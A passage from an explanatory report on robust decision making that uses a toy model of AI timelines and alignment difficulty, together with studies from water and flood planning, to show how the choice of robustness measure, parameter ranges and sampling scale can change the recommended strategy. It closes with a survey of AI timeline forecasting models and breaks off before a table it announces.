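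| Kind of future | Share of futures | Loss with A | Loss with B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strategies succeed | 59.5% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only B succeeds | 24.5% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Both strategies fail | 16% | 100 | 110 | 0 | 10 |

Strategy A has a regret of 90 in 24.5 per cent of futures and none in the rest. Strategy B has a regret of 10 in the other 75.5 per cent. To recommend one of them, the analyst has to reduce each strategy's regrets to a single number.

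| Summary statistic | Strategy A | Strategy B | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret | 90 | 10 | B |
| Average regret | 22.05 | 7.55 | B |
| Upper-quartile regret | 0 | 10 | A |
| Largest loss | 100 | 110 | A |
| Average loss | 40.5 | 26 | B |
| Share of futures in which it is the better strategy | 75.5% | 24.5% | A |

The model, the ranges and the futures are the same in every row, yet each strategy wins three times.

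Upper-quartile regret is the level that a strategy's regret exceeds in no more than a quarter of futures. An analyst might prefer it to the largest regret, which depends on a single extreme future. Here it leaves out all of strategy A's regret, which occurs in 24.5 per cent of futures, just under a quarter. At the 80th percentile, strategy B would do better, with a regret of 10 against strategy A's 90.

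The result also varies from sample to sample. In roughly a third of Latin hypercube samples of 1,000 futures, only B would succeed in more than 250 futures, and the upper quartile would then favour B. An analyst who liked strategy A could keep drawing new samples until one gave the desired answer.

Upper-quartile regret is hard to defend here, since it leaves out a large and avoidable loss in almost a quarter of futures. But largest loss is an old and respectable criterion, and it also favours strategy A. In the worst futures, doubling the speed of research isn't enough, so strategy B leads to the same disaster, plus its own loss of 10. Two officials who both care about the worst case could therefore recommend different strategies if one compares losses and the other compares regrets.

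### Other choices that can change the verdict

The list of options also affects the recommendation here, as it did when a crash programme was added to the choice between acting early and waiting. Suppose strategy C is to pause AI development until the research is finished, which never fails but always incurs a loss of 60. Adding C raises the upper-quartile regret of A from 0 to 40 and leaves that of B at 10, so the recommendation switches from A to B, even though C has the highest upper-quartile regret of the three, at 60.

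The choice of outcome measure also matters. If the analyst records only whether the research is finished in time, strategy B is never worse than strategy A, because the comparison leaves out B's cost. The choice is harder when several groups are affected. *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems* (Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies scenario discovery to drought in the Upper Colorado River basin, which has many water users and also owes water to states downstream. Its method lets analysts try alternative sets of impact measures and see whether the droughts that matter most to one group also matter to the others.

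An analyst who counts failures needs a threshold. If a loss above 50 is a failure, strategy A fails in 40.5 per cent of futures and strategy B in 16 per cent. If a finance ministry set the threshold at 5, B would fail in every future. At a threshold of 105, A never fails and B still fails in 16 per cent of futures, because only B ever loses 110. An analyst could present this odd-looking threshold as the largest loss the country can bear.

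Some inputs never enter the ensemble because the analyst treats them as known. In this example, strategy B always costs 10. It has the lower average regret if it costs less than 24.5, and the lower maximum regret if it costs less than 50. If informed people think it might cost 30, fixing the cost at 10 hides a disagreement that could change which strategy is chosen.

The structure of the model may be the most important choice. The example assumes that strategy B has no effect on when the AI arrives, but some safety research might also make AI more capable and so bring it forward. If strategy B shortened every timeline by more than about 37 per cent, its average loss would be higher than strategy A's. If it halved every timeline, it would fail in exactly the same futures as A and cost 10 more. More sampling can't reveal this problem because every run uses the same assumption. Metzger and colleagues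 found this mechanism problem in written scenarios. They report that models can differ in the same way, with global and European models giving contrasting results for Europe from similar stories.

The choice of box affects what a government does with the results, because a box that describes well where one strategy fails can be a poor guide to when another would help. Suppose the government could tell at the start whether it was inside a given box, and would use strategy B there and strategy A everywhere else. The purest of the three boxes for strategy A, with *T* up to 10 and *D* of at least 10, has a density of 100 per cent. But strategy B also fails in 69 per cent of the futures inside it, because the timelines are so short and alignment so hard. Switching strategies based on this box gives an average loss of 36.25. The largest box, with *T* up to 14 and *D* of at least 6, has a density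 of only 81 per cent but gives an average loss of 26.45. Always using strategy B gives a slightly lower average loss of 26.

### How often measures of robustness disagree

The figures for strategies A and B are invented, so they can't show how often such reversals happen in practice. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, tested this on three real or realistic problems with ten measures. They show that each measure combines three decisions:

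- whether to use the outcomes themselves, the regrets, or only whether each outcome is acceptable
- which futures to count, such as the worst one, a percentile or all of them
- how to combine the results from those futures, for example by averaging them

The problems were water supply in Adelaide (72 options, 125 scenarios), control of Lake Como in Italy (19 options, 28 scenarios), and flood protection on the Waas, an imaginary river based on a branch of the Rhine (11 options, 3,000 scenarios). For every two measures, the researchers calculated the share of pairs of options that both measures ranked in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs. The table compares largest regret with four other measures.

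| Measure compared with largest regret | Adelaide: water supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Waas: flood damage | Waas: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th-percentile regret | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Average outcome | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst outcome | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Shortfalls below the option's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

Much of this favours ensembles, because an analyst who switched from the largest regret to the 90th percentile or the average outcome would rarely change which of two options ranks higher. McPhail and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Lempert and Collins in which maximising expected utility, taking precautions and robust decision making gave similar results.

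The figures for Adelaide are low because many options met demand in no year of their worst scenario, so a measure based on the worst outcome couldn't tell them apart. The measure in the last row adds up how far an option's worse results fall below its own median, so an option that is steadily bad can do well on it. For irrigation from Lake Como, this measure almost reversed the ranking by largest regret, but for flooding on the same lake the two measures agreed on 97 per cent of pairs. An analyst would have had trouble guessing which problem would be sensitive to the choice of measure without running the numbers.

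These percentages don't show how often the top-ranked option changed, which is what a decision maker most needs to know. The options also came from earlier optimisation, so few were obviously bad, which may have made disagreement more common than it would be among options that people simply proposed.

McPhail and colleagues think the circumstances should guide the choice of measure. A city that must not run out of water should count the futures in which supply meets demand, while a government worried about building too much should use regret. The more serious a failure would be, the more weight the analyst should give to extreme futures. This advice reduces the analyst's discretion because it makes some choices hard to defend. But it wouldn't settle the choice between strategies A and B. Failure there is serious, which is a reason to look at extreme futures, but A has the smaller maximum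 loss and B has the smaller maximum regret.

Another remedy is to report several measures. In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) used five measures to design policies for a more sustainable European energy system and concluded that analysts should use more than one. They found it especially useful to show a policy's average performance separately from its variation. Reporting several measures prevents an analyst from quietly showing only the one that favours a preferred policy. But when the measures conflict, someone still has to choose between them, and readers may find several conflicting numbers less helpful than one well-chosen number with an explanation of the choice.

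### What happens when many analysts answer one question

Comparing measures changes one choice at a time, but analysts make many choices at once. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, had 29 teams with 61 analysts use the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin, to 2.93, almost three times the odds.

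The teams all had the same data and did their calculations by computer, but they used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their prior beliefs, their expertise and other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work explained little of the variation in their results. This matters for the argument about ensembles because it shows that results can vary widely even when nobody is trying to favour one.

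Analysts who use ensembles probably have more freedom than these teams had, since they also build the model that produces the data. But they may not need precise estimates. Most of the 29 teams found an effect in the same direction, with a median odds ratio of 1.31, and a ranking of strategies might similarly stay the same even if the numbers behind it differed widely. A direct test would be to give several teams the same policy question, have each build its own ensemble, and compare their recommendations. Including several teams of scenario writers would also be useful, because the case for ensembles depends on whether the writers' recommendations would vary more than those of the ensemble teams.

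Supporters of these methods sometimes concede that some arbitrariness remains. One of them, who had written an online introduction to the methods and recommended them for AI governance, discussed the problem with a reader. The reader objected that minimising the largest regret focuses so heavily on the worst case that it may sacrifice huge benefits or neglect far more likely bad outcomes. The reader added that dropping the least likely worst cases would also be arbitrary, and that it wasn't clear how analysts should judge plausibility.

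The author called the objection justified and agreed that planning for wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. The author still thought the research on selecting scenarios was better than guesswork, though it involves judgement calls, and suggested that it might be best to let the stakeholders help decide. Sharing the decision among more people would make it harder for any one of them to slant the result, but they would still have to decide which extremes are plausible. In an ensemble, the analyst makes much of that decision before the first run, by setting the parameter ranges.

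## What the chosen parameter ranges still decide

In the model with two inputs, strategy A, which continues research at today's pace, fails when alignment difficulty *D* is greater than the timeline *T*. The ensemble sampled *T* evenly from 2 to 22 and *D* evenly from 0 to 20, and strategy A failed in 40.5 per cent of futures. Nothing in the model requires those limits. Another analyst could reasonably extend the range of *T* to 42, and strategy A would then fail in only 20.25 per cent of futures. A third could keep the original range for *T* but extend the range of *D* to 40, and strategy A would then fail in 70 per cent.

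The results depend on the scale used for sampling as well as the limits of the range. An analyst who thinks the difference between 2 and 4 years matters more than the difference between 20 and 22 might sample *T* evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same share of futures. With *T* still running from 2 to 22, half the timelines would then be shorter than 6.6 years, and strategy A would fail in 58.5 per cent of futures.

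The table adds strategy B, which doubles the pace of research at a cost of 10. Failure costs 100 under either strategy.

| Ranges sampled | A fails | B fails | Only B succeeds | Average regret of A | Average regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* 2 to 22, *D* 0 to 20 | 40.5% | 16% | 24.5% | 22.05 | 7.55 |
| *T* 2 to 42, *D* 0 to 20 | 20.25% | 8% | 12.25% | 11.03 | 8.78 |
| *T* 2 to 22, *D* 0 to 40 | 70% | 40.5% | 29.5% | 26.55 | 7.05 |
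| *T* 2 to 22 on a logarithmic scale, *D* 0 to 20 | 58.5% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 22.26 | 7.53 |

### Why even sampling is a weighting

These shares are not probabilities, but each is still an average in which every sampled future counts once, so each part of a range counts in proportion to the number of futures the computer draws from it. When *T* runs to 42, half the futures have timelines longer than 22 years, and strategy A succeeds in all of them. The other half look just like the original ensemble. The new share of failures is therefore

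½ × 40.5% + ½ × 0% = 20.25%.

The wider range gives timelines over 22 years a weight of one half, and the original range gave them a weight of zero. Doubling the range of *D* works the same way, except that strategy A fails in 99.5 per cent of the added futures:

½ × 40.5% + ½ × 99.5% = 70%.

The result of sampling evenly also depends on the scale used. Suppose the model's input were the speed of progress, so that a 10-year timeline became one-tenth of the remaining distance per year. Sampling speeds evenly from 1/22 to 1/2 would cover the same timelines, but strategy A would fail in about 74 per cent of futures. Years, logarithms and speeds are all sensible scales, and each gives a different failure rate.

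Sampling evenly across a range is still common. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025), for example, uses a Latin hypercube sample to spread uncertain prices and demands evenly between a lower and an upper bound, and varies each input independently of the others.

### What stays the same

The rule that strategy A fails when *D* is greater than *T* holds under every range and scale, because it comes from the model's structure. The boxes that PRIM finds are also fairly stable. The box with *T* up to 12 and *D* of at least 8 had 93.3 per cent density and 69.1 per cent coverage. Both figures stay the same when *T* runs to 42, because the added futures all lie outside the box and include no failures. PRIM would need about 14 more cuts to remove them.

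Other changes do affect the box. Extending *D* to 40 raises the box's density to 97.5 per cent but lowers its coverage to 55.7 per cent, because many of the new failures have timelines longer than 12 years. On the logarithmic scale, density is 96.5 per cent and coverage is 74 per cent. These changes are much smaller than those in the share of failures, and the box is still correctly described as short timelines with hard alignment. An analyst who is unsure of the ranges can therefore trust this description more than the share of failures.

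Scenario discovery can only describe failures that occur within the chosen parameter ranges. If *D* ran only from 0 to 2, strategy A would never fail, and PRIM would have no failures to describe.

### When the recommendation changes

In all four rows of the table, strategy B has the lower average regret, but its lead shrinks when *T* runs to 42. Let *p* be the share of futures in which only B succeeds. Strategy A has a regret of 90 in those futures, and strategy B has a regret of 10 in all the others, so A has the lower average regret when 90*p* is less than 10(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is below 10 per cent. If *T* runs from 2 to some upper limit *M* of at least 20, then

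*p* = 98 / (20 × (*M* − 2)).

This equals 10 per cent when *M* is 51, where both strategies have an average regret of 9. When *M* is above 51 years, strategy A has the lower average regret. An analyst who extended the range to 60 years to be open-minded would therefore recommend carrying on at today's pace, despite having learned nothing new about AI.

The logarithmic scale has the opposite effect. It raises strategy A's failure rate by 18 percentage points but hardly changes the comparison between A and B, because most of the extra failures occur in scenarios with timelines so short that B fails too. The choice of sampling can therefore greatly change the reported failure rate without changing which strategy is recommended.

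Minimax regret, by contrast, depends on whether the ranges include any future in which only strategy B succeeds. Extending *T* to 51 years, or to 1,000, leaves strategy A's largest regret at 90 and B's at 10, so minimax regret still favours B. If *T* is at least 10 and *D* is at most 10, the ranges include no future in which only B succeeds. A then never fails, B always wastes 10, and minimax regret favours A.

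Now suppose *T* runs from 10 to 22 and someone raises the upper limit of *D* from 10 to 10.1. Strategy A then fails in about one future in 24,000. Its largest regret rises from 0 to 90, so B becomes the minimax-regret choice. An ensemble of 1,000 futures would have about a 4 per cent chance of including such a failure, so the analyst would probably still report that A is better.

### Why the largest regret can lie at a corner

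For an important class of models, the range limits alone determine the largest regret. Suppose there are *n* uncertain inputs, θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>n</sub>, and that the payoff of each strategy *s* is linear in them:

*v*<sub>s</sub>(θ) = *a*<sub>s</sub> + *b*<sub>s1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>sn</sub>θ<sub>n</sub>.

With *k* standing for any strategy on the list, the regret of *s* is

regret(*s*, θ) = max over *k* of [*v*<sub>k</sub>(θ) − *v*<sub>s</sub>(θ)].

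Each expression in the brackets is the difference between two linear functions, so it is also linear. The largest of several linear functions is convex, meaning that a straight line joining two points on its graph never passes below the graph between them. Therefore, regret along any line segment is no higher than at the worse of the two ends.

The ranges of the inputs form a box with a corner for every combination of upper and lower limits. If we take any future in the box and move one input to whichever of its limits gives the higher regret, while holding the others fixed, regret can't fall. After we do this for each of the *n* inputs in turn, the future is at a corner, and its regret is at least as high as at the start. So no future in the box has a higher regret than the worst corner. The same argument works if payoffs contain products of different inputs, such as population times output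 per person, because regret is still convex in each input separately.

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that costs *c* and halves the harm from AI accidents, *h*. The loss is *h* without the rule and *c* + *h*/2 with it. If *h* runs from 0 to 60 and *c* from 5 to 15, the parameter space has four corners.

| Harm, *h* | Cost, *c* | Regret without the rule | Regret with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
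| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 60 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 60 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | | **25** | **15** |

An analyst using minimax regret would choose the rule. If the range of harm had stopped at 30, the largest regret without the rule would have been 10, and the analyst would have rejected the rule. The choice changes at an upper limit of 40. Adding any number of futures between the limits does not change the choice.

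Random sampling may also miss an important corner, meaning a combination in which every input is at one end of its range. With ten inputs, a random future has a one in ten billion chance of falling in the tenth of every range nearest a given corner. Latin hypercube sampling doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each of ten inputs adds up to 10 points of regret as it moves from its best limit to its worst, so the maximum is 100. The largest regret in 1,000 random futures would typically be a little under 80, and drawing ten times as many would add only about 5 points. An analyst could find the exact maximum by running all 1,024 corners, but the 43 inputs in RAND's 2003 study have almost nine trillion corners, which is too many to run.

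In some problems, the worst future for a choice can be identified without searching through every possible future. Suppose a planner must choose projects from a list and knows only the range of each project's cost. According to *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022), the worst future for any choice is one in which every chosen project costs as much as its range allows and every rejected project costs as little. Finding the choice with the smallest maximum regret can still be extremely hard. In *Linear Objective Problems*, Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026) proved a general theorem covering more than 50 classic optimisation problems. Under standard assumptions about computation, the minimax regret versions of these problems cannot be expressed as reasonably small integer linear programs, the usual tool for such problems.

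The corner result does not apply to strategies A and B, because their losses jump from 0 to 100 when they fail. At the four corners of the original ranges, either strategy A succeeds or both strategies fail, so A has no regret at any of them. An analyst who tested only the corners would conclude that A never has regret and miss its regret of 90 in the futures between them. Analysts should check the shape of the payoffs before relying on the corners.

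### How a few extreme scenarios decide

In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) proved a related result for analysts who use a finite list of scenarios to choose an amount, such as how much power-station capacity to buy. He studied minimax regret, which planners in Great Britain used for this problem under the name "least worst regret". If costs are convex in the amount chosen, two extreme scenarios always determine the answer. One makes buying too little costly, the other makes buying too much costly, and the recommended amount balances them.

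Suppose five scenarios require 50, 52, 55, 58 and 70 gigawatts, and regret is proportional to the gap between what the country buys and what it needs. The minimax regret choice is to buy 60 gigawatts, halfway between the lowest and highest requirements. Planners could refine or even delete the three middle scenarios without changing that choice, but raising the highest requirement from 70 to 80 gigawatts would raise it to 65.

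Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, extend this to decisions about several amounts at once. With *n* amounts to choose, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. They acknowledge that minimax regret appeals to public bodies because it follows a clear procedure and needs no probabilities, but conclude that it often replaces an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. This criticism also applies to an ensemble, since its most extreme futures depend on the limits the analyst set.

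### Evidence from water planning

Water planners have tested how much the design of an ensemble matters in more realistic models. The study of the Colorado River basin, *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, by Quinn and colleagues (2020), compared four ways of drawing futures for the hundreds of users who hold rights to the river's water:

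- even, independent samples centred on recent history
- futures based on climate projections
- futures based on reconstructions of the distant past
- even, independent samples wide enough to span the other three

The first and last designs both follow the usual "neutral" method and differ only in their ranges. The other two also change how the inputs vary together, so the ranges don't explain all the differences between the four designs.

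The designs gave different results for which inputs mattered most and how users ranked by robustness. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the distribution of shortages among users could also vary starkly. Planners use such results to decide what to monitor, and if they watch the wrong factor, they may get no warning that a policy is about to fail. Discussing this work, which he co-authored, Reed (2020) concluded in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems, and that analysts should vary the design of the ensemble as well as the inputs.

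*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) gave a more reassuring result. It used a simple model of a town that discharges phosphorus into a lake. Controlling the pollution costs money, but too much pollution can push the lake past a tipping point. The team compared 4,611 pollution plans over 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios each. Some sets covered the space of five uncertain inputs evenly, while others clustered around four contrasting futures or ran in a line from the worst conditions to the best. With three measures of performance, this produced almost 249 million results.

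The choice of scenarios often changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10 per cent, but it usually had little effect on how the plans ranked. The number of scenarios also mattered little. The main exceptions were measures that depend on the shape of the results, such as how skewed they are. These measures also disagreed most with the others in the team's 2018 comparison. Rankings were also less stable when the team judged plans by their best case. Almost every plan could keep the lake clean all the time if conditions were good enough, so most plans tied and small changes reordered them.

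This is good news for analysts who only want to rank options, and it fits the logarithmic version of the AI example, in which the share of failures changed greatly but the recommendation stayed the same. But every set of scenarios in the lake study used the same limits for the five inputs, so the study tested the effect of sampling different parts of the ranges, but not of widening or narrowing them. An algorithm had also selected all the plans for doing well in one reference scenario, so the result might differ for a more varied set of plans.

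The most direct evidence that the width of a range matters comes from airport planning. McPhail and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau compared a fixed plan with one that adapts as demand changes. The fixed plan did better over a narrow range of future demand, and the adaptive plan did better over a wide one. Flexibility is worth paying for only if conditions may change a lot, so whoever sets the range can largely decide whether the airport should pay for it.

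### Very wide ranges

One response is to make the ranges wide enough that no one could object that something was left out. Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, make a similar recommendation, advising analysts to sample evenly over extended ranges. They analysed a reservoir system in Ethiopia four times, drawing climate and economic inputs from an even distribution, a bell-shaped one and a wider version of each. The wider versions gave lower robustness scores, and the choice of distribution could change which weaknesses they found through scenario discovery.

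This is sensible advice for finding weaknesses, because too narrow a range can hide a failure completely, and the main drawback of extra width is more runs. In the AI example, PRIM can trim off irrelevant long timelines. But scores still depend on the ranges chosen, even when those ranges are wide. The table shows what happens to average regret when the analyst makes one or both ranges ten times wider.

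| Ranges sampled | Only B succeeds | Lower average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original (*T* 2 to 22, *D* 0 to 20) | 24.5% | B |
| Wider timeline (*T* 2 to 202, *D* 0 to 20) | 2.45% | A |
| Wider difficulty (*T* 2 to 22, *D* 0 to 200) | 6% | A |
| Both wider (*T* 2 to 202, *D* 0 to 200) | 25% | B |

Both strategies usually succeed when timelines are very long and usually fail when alignment is very hard. In both cases, doubling the pace of research rarely changes the outcome, so strategy A wins. If the analyst widens both ranges together, strategy B wins again. An analyst who makes the ranges "as wide as possible" therefore still has to decide how far to widen each one relative to the other.

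Widening a parameter range can raise a strategy's largest regret but never lower it. Minimax regret therefore comes to depend on increasingly extreme futures, which are usually the ones people know least about.

### Ranges set by the disputing parties

The analyst could instead let the people who disagree set the ranges. Then no single person chooses them, and the parties have little reason to complain that the analysis ignored their views. But the usual way of combining their ranges can produce a recommendation that none of them supports.

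Suppose an optimist thinks *T* is between 10 and 22 and *D* is between 0 and 10. Strategy A never fails in these futures, so strategy B would waste money. A pessimist thinks *T* is between 2 and 5 and *D* is between 12 and 20. Both strategies always fail in these futures, so B would again waste money. The optimist and the pessimist would both choose A, even though their ranges don't overlap.

To include both views, an analyst might take the lowest and highest values that anyone gave for each input. This produces the original ranges, with *T* from 2 to 22 and *D* from 0 to 20, over which strategy B has both the lower average regret and the lower maximum regret. But 64 per cent of these futures fit neither view, and strategy B's whole advantage comes from them. Any weighted average of the two views would still favour strategy A.

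The analyst may have a good reason to include the middle ground, since both parties could be overconfident. But neither party chose those futures, and the analyst should say so. Analysing each party's ranges separately first would be clearer. If the recommendations agree, the dispute about ranges may not matter. If they differ, everyone can see what the dispute is about.

*Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examines the management of a reservoir in Tanzania's Rufiji basin. An algorithm searched for robust designs under different groups of climate scenarios, and the resulting designs differed in important ways. These differences matter most when decision-makers trust different climate scenarios.

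Letting the parties set ranges also gives them a chance to steer the result. Someone who favours strategy A could propose timelines of up to 60 years and appear merely cautious. If the comparison uses minimax regret, getting one extreme limit accepted may be enough to change which strategy comes out ahead.

### Break-even values instead of shares

A better reply is to report what people would have to believe to prefer each strategy, rather than shares. Only Strategy B succeeds when *D* is greater than *T* but no more than twice *T*, and B is worth its cost, on average, if the chance of such a future is more than 10 per cent. This threshold is the cost of B divided by the loss from failure, and it is the same for every range and scale in the earlier tables.

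The parties can now argue about one factual question: is there more than a 10 per cent chance that alignment takes longer than the time available, but no more than twice as long? The optimist and the pessimist would both say no, for opposite reasons. The 51-year limit for the timeline is also a break-even value, but it is much less useful because it describes where an analyst's range would have to stop, and nobody can have evidence about that.

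Some break-even values depend on the parameter ranges, although this one doesn't, because strategy B saves the same amount in every future where it alone succeeds. Suppose the loss were instead 10 for each research-year left undone when the AI arrives. B would then reduce the loss whenever strategy A failed, by an amount that varied between futures. Over the original ranges, B would save an average of 38.9 in the futures where A fails, so it would be worth its cost of 10 if A had more than about a 26 per cent chance of failing. If *D* ran to 40, the average saving would be 76.5 and the break-even chance would fall to about 13 per cent. Extending *T* to 42 would leave it at 26 per cent, because that adds no futures where A fails.

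The break-even probability of about 18 per cent for Safety Valve in RAND's 2003 study has the same weakness, because the parameter ranges affected which failures the ensemble contained. To address this, an analyst can recalculate the break-even value under several ranges and report how much it moves. People still have to judge whether the true probability is above or below it.

### Adding probabilities afterwards

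The last reply is to sample evenly at first and apply people's beliefs to the results later. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, do this without any new runs. They give each future a weight:

weight = how likely the future is under a given belief ÷ how likely the computer was to draw it.

The share of failures under that belief is then the total weight of the failures divided by the number of futures. For instance, the original ensemble for strategy A can be reweighted to give the result for the logarithmic scale. Each future gets a weight of about 8.34/*T*, which is about 4.2 for a timeline of 2 years and 0.4 for one of 22 years. The weighted share of failures is 58.5 per cent, apart from sampling error.

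Ciullo and colleagues applied the method to flood protection along the River Po in Italy. They ran 4,500 simulations of a flood with an annual probability of 0.2 per cent and compared doing nothing, raising levees and strengthening them. The main deep uncertainty was the water level at which each of 52 stretches of levee would break. They sampled this level evenly between the top of the levee and 2 metres below it. They then tested 15 beliefs about the levees' strength, with the average breaking level between 0.6 and 1.3 metres below the top.

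Measures ranked higher if they were more likely to keep damage below a set threshold. In two of the five areas that flooded, the same measure came first under even sampling and under all 15 beliefs. In two others, the best choice switched between raising the levees and doing nothing, depending on beliefs about how weak the levees were. In the fifth, strengthening came first under even sampling, with an 81 per cent chance of staying below the threshold against 75 per cent for the alternatives, but under none of the 15 beliefs.

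The method shows people which beliefs would change the decision, so they can concentrate on those. It also works well with wide ranges, because the analyst can include extreme futures in the ensemble and let each party give them little weight. This removes much of the distortion in the earlier tables. But reweighting can't add a future that the computer never drew. If *T* stops at 22, the ensemble can't represent the view of someone who thinks there is an even chance of a longer timeline. And if someone is confident that *T* is between 2 and 3, only about 50 of 1,000 evenly drawn futures fall in that range, which makes the result less precise.

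Someone must also choose which beliefs to test. Ciullo and colleagues gave all 15 beliefs the same bell shape and spread for simplicity, and say that in practice experts should supply them. If the experts can give only a range of probabilities, the corner problem returns. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) proves that expected regret is convex in the probabilities, so the worst case lies at an extreme point of the set the analyst allows. In the AI example, suppose informed people put the chance that only strategy B would succeed between 2 and 30 per cent. The largest expected regret is then 20 for strategy A and 8 for strategy B, so minimax regret selects B. If the analyst lowers the upper limit to 15 per cent, A's figure falls to 5 while B's stays at 8, and minimax regret selects A instead.

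## Timelines and alignment difficulty as model inputs

The two-input model treats the timeline *T* and alignment difficulty *D* as numbers that a computer can draw from a range. To test a real AI strategy this way, an analyst would have to decide what each number measures and what to base the limits of its range on. Forecasters have done much of this work for timelines but very little for alignment difficulty.

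### Sampling a date or sampling its causes

The simplest approach is to sample the date when advanced AI arrives. This requires no theory of AI progress, and people with different theories can all suggest dates. The alternative is to sample the causes of that date, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI, and calculate the date with a model. The results are then easier to act on, because a government can monitor growth in computing power but can't observe how many years away advanced AI is.

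The evidence is also better for some causes than for dates. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific timeline predictions as a weak one. They cite an analysis of 95 AI predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had failed. But an analyst who samples causes must also choose a model to turn them into a date.

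### Models based on computing power

In her report *Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when developers could afford it. Her median estimate was about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates of the brain's computing power span orders of magnitude, and modest changes to one input, biological efficiency, can move the date by decades.

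The effect of such a disagreement depends on other inputs. Suppose two people disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how much computing power is needed. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, close to the recent rate, their forecast dates will be about 4 years apart. If growth slows to 50 per cent a year, the gap will be about 17 years.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it, the model splits research into many tasks. One important input is the increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software) that AI needs to go from automating 20 per cent of the tasks to all of them. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Newer data on computing power and software bring the predicted date forward to the late 2020s or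 early 2030s.

GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, takes a similar approach and adds the wider economy. With its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. Epoch AI's *epoch impact report 2025* highlights results in which society reinvests more than a fifth of each year's output in AI and growth becomes explosive, even when it is uncertain how much work AI can automate. Epoch AI says the model still needs calibrating against real-world data. Because a model like GATE produces economic outcomes as well as dates, an analyst doing robust decision making (RDM) could use it to compare policies by their effect on income.

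A 2025 simulation by Davidson and Tom Houlden, published by the research organisation Forethought, begins after AI has automated AI research, the point at which most timeline models stop. It estimates how fast software would then improve without more hardware. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that this would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

The crucial input in such models is how long each doubling of capability takes relative to the last. If the first doubling takes a year and this ratio is 0.7, ten doublings take 3.2 years. If the ratio is 1.2, they take 26 years. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model has a similar ratio for the case in which only AI's judgement about research improves. The median ratio was 1.2, but 38 per cent of simulations had a ratio below 1 and 17 per cent below 0.7. The simulations therefore include both runaway acceleration and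 gradual slowdown.

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model or tried hard to break either one. In Davidson's model, the most uncertain inputs, the speed and limit of research automation, also have the most influence on the result. An analyst could therefore sample those inputs widely, but that wouldn't reveal a coding error or a cause the model leaves out.

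### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*. Its current model has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete.
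3. AI improves itself, possibly until it is far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task.

The first version estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The model adjusts the trend for growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with AI research. Each forecaster chooses a distribution for every input, and the computer draws from those distributions thousands of times. Some inputs are based on data, but the group calls the others "intuitive guesses".

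This is Monte Carlo forecasting, not RDM, but an analyst could reuse the same equations with evenly sampled ranges.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, did not treat its output as the full range of uncertainty. His settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also gave a one in ten chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after 2085, while the model gave the same chance of arrival after 2062.

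In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group also published a simplified uplift model with only three inputs, which makes it easy to see how each one affects the date. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

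months to Automated Coder = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>[(*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U*<sub>now</sub> − 1)],

where *d* is the doubling time in months, *U*<sub>now</sub> is today's uplift and *U*<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift at which AI could replace all the coders. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 5 months, 2 and 20. The table changes one input at a time to another value that the group discusses.

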